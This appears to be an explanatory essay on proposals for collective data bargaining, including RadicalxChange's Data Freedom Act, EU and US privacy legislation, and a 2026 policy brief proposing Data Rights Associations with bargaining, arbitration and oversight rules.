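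California's CCPA lets people appoint an authorised agent to ask a business to disclose, correct or delete their information, or to stop selling it. A coalition could therefore organise a mass opt-out, but this would not generally stop a business from using the information. The coalition also could not license information it obtained as an agent, because the state's regulations let agents use it only to handle requests, verify them and prevent fraud. The law voids contracts that waive the rights it grants, so members could still request copies of their own data during a strike. The SECURE Data Act, a federal privacy bill proposed in 2026, is also limited to individual rights.

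The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a proposed package of amendments to simplify EU law, would repeal the Data Governance Act. Parts of it would move into the 2023 Data Act, according to Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2026). Registration would become voluntary for data intermediaries. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that this would weaken the link between an intermediary's official label and its enforceable duties.

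The national governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that they want to let companies train AI on personal data without consent when the companies have a "legitimate interest" in doing so, though people could still object. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament settles its own position, probably in February 2027. The 2022 Act remains in force until the two sides agree and the changes take effect.

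The governments' position on AI would weaken a coalition's strike, because members can't put pressure on a company by withholding consent it doesn't need. The coalition would have to get them to object instead. The European Commission also proposed letting companies refuse some requests for copies of personal data made for reasons other than data protection. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work, and that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Omnibus would weaken workers' data rights. Limiting these requests could also make it harder to investigate a company by pooling them, as in Ausloos's credit-agency case.

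## How advocates responded and how the proposal changed

### Support for the principle

About 70 people signed RadicalxChange's open letter on data governance in August 2021. About a dozen listed the foundation or one of its local groups as their affiliation. The others included the economist Daron Acemoglu, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang, and Anne-Marie Slaughter of New America, a think tank. Siddarth and Viljoen also signed.

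The letter set out six principles. Its signatories wanted the law to treat data as shared, and to stop dividing it into personal and non-personal, because most of it is "interpersonal". They wanted independent intermediaries that answer to the people they represent, and power spread among many such bodies. They also wanted people to be able to find out how organisations use their data, including whether they use it to discriminate. In the last principle, they endorsed other reforms, such as data portability and better antitrust law.

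The letter did not mention the Data Freedom Act, and RadicalxChange acknowledged that the signatories might "differ on specifics". Two of them, Paul Keller and Alek Tarkowski, came from Open Future, a European think tank. Such a difference emerged in 2025, when the European Commission asked for views on data policy. Open Future proposed a European Data Commons in *Our submission to the European Commission's consultation on the Data Union Strategy* (2025), while RadicalxChange asked for collective bargaining. The letter is good evidence that many specialists wanted shared governance of data, but not that they wanted to force companies to bargain.

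### Disagreements about rights and payment

RadicalxChange had already debated whether people needed more shared control at all. In January 2021, Morone, Prewitt and colleagues discussed this in *Data Agency* with Kaliya Young, who works on open standards for online identity, and Nick Vincent, who studies how people can use the data they produce as leverage. Vincent signed the letter that summer and in 2025 co-wrote a paper with Prewitt on collective bargaining as a remedy for the concentration of power in AI.

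The signatories wanted to move beyond treating data as a matter of individual rights. In *Data protection beyond data rights*, Jamie Duncan of the University of Toronto found that most proposals for intermediaries were instead meant to add to those rights. Duncan compared data trusts, cooperatives, unions and decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on blockchain software. People with very different politics supported these bodies, and Duncan thought this gave lawmakers an opportunity. But he chose his examples to show the variety of proposals, so the study can't be used to estimate how many people would join such a body.

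Other advocates objected to paying people for their data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued in 2020 that such payments treat privacy as a commodity, and that people short of money would be under the most pressure to sell. It was criticising "data dividends" rather than the Act, but the two ideas had supporters in common. A co-founder of the Data Dividend Project spoke on RadicalxChange's panel of people building coalitions, *Data Coalitions in Development* (Good, Liang and Bowen, 2021).

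The objection applies to any coalition that aims mainly to earn income. Bargaining might raise the price, but members who needed the money would still have a reason to vote for a sale. The objection is much weaker against a coalition that people join to keep their data private. The note *Data Unions* accepted the case for collective bodies but, at least for location data, not the case for letting people choose among them.

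### Coalitions without a law

By 2023, Henderson and Prewitt did not expect legislation soon. They thought any law strong enough to be useful would threaten powerful interests. They therefore asked what coalitions could do without the state, and hoped some would grow large enough for governments to notice.

Members could leak the coalition's data, so Henderson and Prewitt proposed making leaked information harder to believe. Suppose a coalition wants to assure a member, Alice, that some fact is true. It sends her a cryptographic proof that either the fact is true or the sender is Alice. Alice knows she didn't make the proof, so she can trust the fact. But if she passes the proof to Bob, he can't rule out that she made it herself. This works only when Bob has no other way to check the fact. A company, for example, could compare a leaked shopping history with its own sales records.

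A harder problem was deciding whether to answer a request for information. Henderson and Prewitt imagined Charlie, who is visiting Chicago for a weekend and wants to know where to go on Saturday night. His software has data showing that he loves sugary soda, which he would rather keep secret. One coalition's data would lead him to Sweet Tooth, but that coalition permits only uses of its data that support healthy choices.

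The coalition may work out Charlie's secret if it sees both his question and the answer, but it can no longer withhold the answer once Charlie has seen it. So both sides give their information to a neutral escrow agent, which may be a person or a program. The agent runs the query in a secure system, sees the question and the answer, and decides whether to release the answer.

The agent's decision might depend on what it must tell the coalition. If it has to report who asked, the question and the answer, it might refuse, because the report would expose Charlie. If it has to report only Charlie's name and the answer, it might tell him about Sweet Tooth. Henderson and Prewitt admitted that a coalition could still infer his tastes from enough such answers.

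Their solution protects Charlie better than it protects the coalition. Sweet Tooth is an unhealthy choice whatever the agent reports, and they did not explain why the agent could override the coalition's rule. If the agent refused to answer, Charlie could still guess why, provided he knew that the coalition blocked only unhealthy suggestions.

The agent would also have a lot of power. Henderson and Prewitt wanted an appeals process and a tamper-proof log that regulators or other agents could audit. They suggested that the Open Data Institute or MyData Global, two civil society organisations, could take on the role. They left the detailed rules to later research and warned that powerful interests might seek out the most lenient agents. They also suggested that a monopoly platform could referee between coalitions operating inside it until the state stepped in, which is hard to reconcile with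 Prewitt's earlier demand that coalitions be wholly independent of such companies.

Voluntary projects can test parts of the idea. For *The Call*, a 2024 exhibition at the Serpentine in London, the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded 15 choirs from around the UK to train AI models. The project included an experiment with a data trust to govern the recordings. The singers had made this dataset on purpose and knew who was in it, and they did not have to negotiate with a company that already held their recordings. Governing data that millions of people produce unintentionally would be much harder.

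The foundation also hoped that software would give producers of information more control. *EU Data Union Strategy* (Henderson and Lakoubay, 2025) recommended Syft, a free program from the nonprofit OpenMined. A data union could use Syft to control who may use its members' work, how much of it, and at what price, and to charge for each use. That could help a news publisher sell access to unpublished archives or fresh reporting, but it would do little about articles that an AI company had already copied from the web.

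### Testing the claims of influence

Henderson and Lakoubay wrote to the European Commission as it prepared its Data Union Strategy. They asked it to support "sectoral data bargaining", in which union representatives would negotiate prices and licensing terms for a whole sector so that AI companies could not bypass them. RadicalxChange now says the Act's principles "greatly influenced" policy discussions such as the strategy.

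The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025) does not propose unions that bargain over data, and it does not mention RadicalxChange. It aims to make more data available for AI, simplify the rules, and protect European interests when data crosses borders. It would set up "data labs" to help companies and researchers voluntarily pool data and prepare it for training AI. Its plan to loosen the rules for intermediaries through the Digital Omnibus went against what RadicalxChange wanted.

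The strategy's name is no evidence of influence either. "Union" refers to the European Union, and the Commission was already using the name on 23 May 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches consultation on its future Data Union Strategy* (2025), two months before Henderson and Lakoubay published their submission. The closest overlap is that the labs would use privacy tools such as federated learning, which many other organisations also recommend. RadicalxChange's earlier contacts with European officials may have had some effect, but nothing in the strategy shows it.

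The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), has a little more in common with the Data Freedom Act. It covers personal data as well as copyrighted work. Anyone whose data a company used without their express, prior consent could sue for their actual losses, three times the company's profits from that use, or $1,000, whichever was greatest. A company could not require people to consent to more than its service reasonably required before letting them use it. The bill would also void agreements that stop people from suing together.

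But the bill would not create coalitions or require anyone to bargain with them. Its one reference to collective bargaining concerns arbitration clauses in ordinary labour contracts. It would strengthen individual consent, the approach that Prewitt and his colleagues thought inadequate, and a company could still buy consent from one person at a time. If Congress passed the bill, coalitions might gain some power indirectly, because companies would lose more when people refused consent. The bill could therefore help the foundation's cause, but that is not evidence that the foundation inspired it.

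### A new proposal for families and AI

The proposal changed most in August 2026, when Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, published a policy brief with Prewitt, Lacey Strahm of OpenMined, and Viljoen. Cochrane had convened the working group behind the brief. The co-authors noted that they did not all endorse every argument in it.

The brief was written for a different audience than Prewitt's in 2020. The earlier case for the Act was about inequality, privacy and the power of platforms. The brief adds marriage, religion and parental authority, and warns about AI companions that replace human relationships. It treats communities such as families, churches and schools as the basic units of digital governance. This fits Duncan's finding that collective data governance appeals to people across political lines.

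Some of the evidence about families offers little support for bargaining. Cochrane and colleagues cited a working paper which estimated that the iPhone may explain 33% to 52% of the fall in American fertility since the mid-2000s. Even if so, better terms for data would not necessarily lead people to use their phones less. The case for bargaining is stronger where the harm comes from a particular use of data. For example, parents might want to stop a company from using their family's conversations to train an AI companion.

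The brief replaces data coalitions with Data Rights Associations and proposes three legal rights. The right of digital association would let people and small organisations form, join and leave associations. The right to collective informational bargaining would let an association with enough members compel a company to negotiate. The right to fair representation would require an association's officers to act with care and loyalty and to disclose what members need to know, and members could sue if officers breached these duties.

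People could belong to several associations, as they could to several coalitions, but would generally have only one set of negotiated terms for each product. Someone might use one association for Google Search and another for Google's app store. People could leave an association after giving notice or during set periods. The brief does not specify how long these periods would be, though their length matters for the same reason as the length of delegation in Prewitt's earlier proposal.

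### Bargaining and arbitration

An association could trigger negotiations if 25,000 of its members used a company's product, or if its members together brought the company an estimated $1 million a year. It could also do so by showing that a product was seriously harming a community, such as parents whose children are addicted to a feed. Cochrane and colleagues offered these thresholds only as examples, but their version of the duty to bargain is much more concrete than Prewitt's.

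These thresholds are low for the largest companies. A service with a billion users could in theory face 40,000 associations of 25,000 people each. The company, or a majority of the associations, could therefore ask for joint talks, and a regulator or a neutral third party would decide how many groups the company had to negotiate with. The associations would first try to form these groups themselves. If too many failed, the regulator would put them all in one unit, where each class of association (small, medium and large) could block a deal by a two-thirds vote.

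Joint talks would make bargaining practical but somewhat reduce variety. Cochrane and colleagues objected to government regulation partly because it imposes one set of rules on people with different values. A small religious association could face much the same problem inside a large bargaining unit.

Once talks began, both sides would have to bargain in good faith. A company could not refuse to meet, withhold relevant information, or give benefits to an association's representatives to influence them. These rules come largely from American labour law. If the two sides still could not agree, each would submit a final offer and a neutral panel would choose one. This would give both sides a reason to be moderate, because the panel would be likely to reject an extreme offer.

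Arbitration provides a way out of deadlock that Prewitt's earlier account lacked, but it also takes away the coalition's veto. Cochrane and colleagues emphasised that the panel could impose the association's terms on a company that stalls, but the panel could also choose the company's offer. An association might, for example, refuse on religious grounds to let a company train AI companions on its members' conversations. The brief lets associations forbid uses they have not agreed to, but does not explain whether they would keep that right after losing in arbitration.

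Members would be better protected during a dispute than in Prewitt's imagined strike against Slack. A company could not charge people more or give them worse service because they belonged to an association. It also could not reward people for not joining, or make separate offers to members without the association's permission. These rules address Prewitt's worry that companies would tempt people to cross the picket line.

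The associations could also bargain over much more than data. The brief's examples include parental controls, notifications, and a right to appeal when a platform removes a post. This broader scope would make the associations more useful to parents and political groups, but it would also make arbitration harder, since a panel that can judge a fair price for data may have no special insight into what a social network should publish.

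### Non-members and rival associations

Prewitt's coalitions would have had no obligations to people outside them. Under the 2026 proposal, a company would have to extend association members' protections to similar users who belonged to no association, if those protections could apply generally, as a ban on selling information to data brokers could. The most protective terms would apply by default, though a user could opt out. Payments for members' work would still go only to members.

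This helps outsiders but weakens the reason to join. If an association wins strong privacy terms, everyone gets them, including people who paid no fees, but it can keep any royalties it wins for its members. The rules therefore favour associations that seek money over those that seek privacy, despite the proposal's concern for both.

Rival associations would have stronger remedies than the profit-sharing and mediation in the Data Freedom Act. An association could ask a court or arbitrator for damages, or for an order to stop another association from allowing a use of data that unreasonably harmed its members' rights. The association of the stricter of the two neighbours, for example, could try to block the release of the other's location data, but it would have to show that the harm was unreasonable before the data was released.

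### Oversight and funding

RadicalxChange had left oversight to unnamed "government bodies", but Cochrane and colleagues suggested the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission or a state agency. The regulator would certify associations that were nonprofits or had no shareholders, belonged to their members, stayed solvent and had enough technical expertise. It could audit them and revoke their licences.

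An association would also have to serve the public interest, judged by factors like those the Federal Communications Commission uses for broadcast licences. That standard is broad, and associations may want to negotiate over political speech. A government that disliked an association's demands could threaten its licence. The risk would be smaller if the law based certification only on finances, independence and proper elections.

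Not everyone would always get a vote in elections. A church, school or household could join as a community, and the brief would let regulators accept some churches and schools as representative even if their members don't elect the leaders. One reason it gives is that people can usually leave them easily. Being able to leave is a poor substitute for a vote, and a teenager who disagrees with their parents can't easily leave a household.

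The brief does not settle how associations would be funded. They could charge members, collect fees from companies at rates fixed by law, keep a share of members' payments, or take donations. They might also take an equity stake in the value that members' data generates. Membership fees would best protect their independence. An association funded by a share of sales would have a reason to sell more data, and one with a stake in a product's success might hesitate to restrict it.

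### Whether it would work in practice

The brief addresses whether such rights are practical, though it has no separate section on objections. Cochrane and colleagues pointed to farmers' cooperatives, which Congress allowed to bargain collectively in 1922, and to the organisations that collect royalties for musicians. Both were controversial at first and later became ordinary. But farmers and musicians had a clear product to sell, and most people don't think of their location or browsing history as a product.

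Advocates relied on newer technology to check that companies keep their promises. Apple's servers for AI requests can prove to an iPhone which software they are running before the iPhone sends any data. Employers in greater Boston calculate the area's wage gaps without revealing anyone's salary. An association could combine such methods to confirm that a company had kept members' conversations out of a training dataset. The examples show that the separate tools work, but auditing a large AI company's whole training process would be a much bigger task.

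Advocates also had to explain why people would take part. Facebook let users vote on its data policies from 2009 but dropped the scheme in 2012 because few people voted. Cochrane and colleagues blamed the design, since users understood much less than the company and could vote only on options it had written. Associations could hire experts and draft their own proposals. But members would still have to pay attention, and many people ignored Facebook's votes even though voting took only a few minutes.

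Cochrane and colleagues suggested software that would learn a person's values and match them with a suitable association. Companies could even require users to join an association, as long as the companies did not choose which one. Either method could build a large membership quickly, but people who joined this way would be less likely to notice if the association's leaders stopped representing them.
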